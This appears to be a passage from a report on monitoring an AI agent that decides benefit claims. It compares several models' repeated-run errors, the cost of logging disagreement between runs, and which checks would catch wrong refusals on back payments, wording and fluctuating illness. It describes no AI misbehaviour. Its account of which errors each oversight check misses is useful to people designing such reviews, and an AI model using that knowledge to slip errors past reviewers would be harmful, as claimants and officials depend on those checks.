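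| Model | Questions wrong all three times | Questions right once or twice | Share of wrong answers a log would flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31 | 11 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 13 | 21% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 84 | 100 | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 15 | 28 | 49% |

These shares are minimums, because a model may also have given different wrong answers to a question it never got right. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were about equally accurate (11% and 13% of their answers were wrong), but the share detectable from a log is more than twice as large for Sonnet.

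Ten extra runs make each decision about eleven times as expensive to compute. If each run cost 5 cents, for example, logging extra runs for all 10,000 claims would cost the agency another $5,000 a month. Logging them for one claim in 20 would cost $250 and still show which kinds of claim produce disagreement between runs, though it would miss most of the individual errors. An agent that changes files or sends messages would also need a safe copy of its environment for the extra runs.

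A log can also give claimants an obvious reason to appeal, for example if they learn that four of the ten hidden decisions were approvals. An agency might object to keeping a log for that reason, even though claimants would benefit from it.

Officials who review only the claims flagged in the log will miss the back-payment errors, because all ten samples repeat them. An agency that can do 300 blind reviews a month could draw half the claims from the log and half at random.

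### The checks compared

The table shows how each check would deal with the agency's 600 wrong refusals.

| Check | What it needs | Back payments (200) | Wording (100) | Fluctuating illness (300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference set | Right decisions on a secret, up-to-date set of claims | Found if the set includes such claims | Found if the set includes such claims | Missed if the officials who write the answers are also too strict |
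| Planted errors | Realistic wrong decisions that the agency can withdraw | Not tested, but shows whether reviewers would notice | Not tested | Not tested |
| Rewording | Several versions of a claim with the same meaning | Missed | Found | Missed |
| Altering a fact | A rule about how the fact should affect the decision | Found if somebody tests back payments | Mostly missed | Missed without a clear rule |
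| Comparison with another measure | Health records for both approved and refused claimants | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Random blind review of 150 claims | Two weeks of an official's time, and someone to settle disagreements | Probably found | Probably found, but may look like a one-off | Missed if the reviewers are also too strict |
| Logged disagreement | Extra runs, and officials to read the flagged claims | Missed | Found | Missed |
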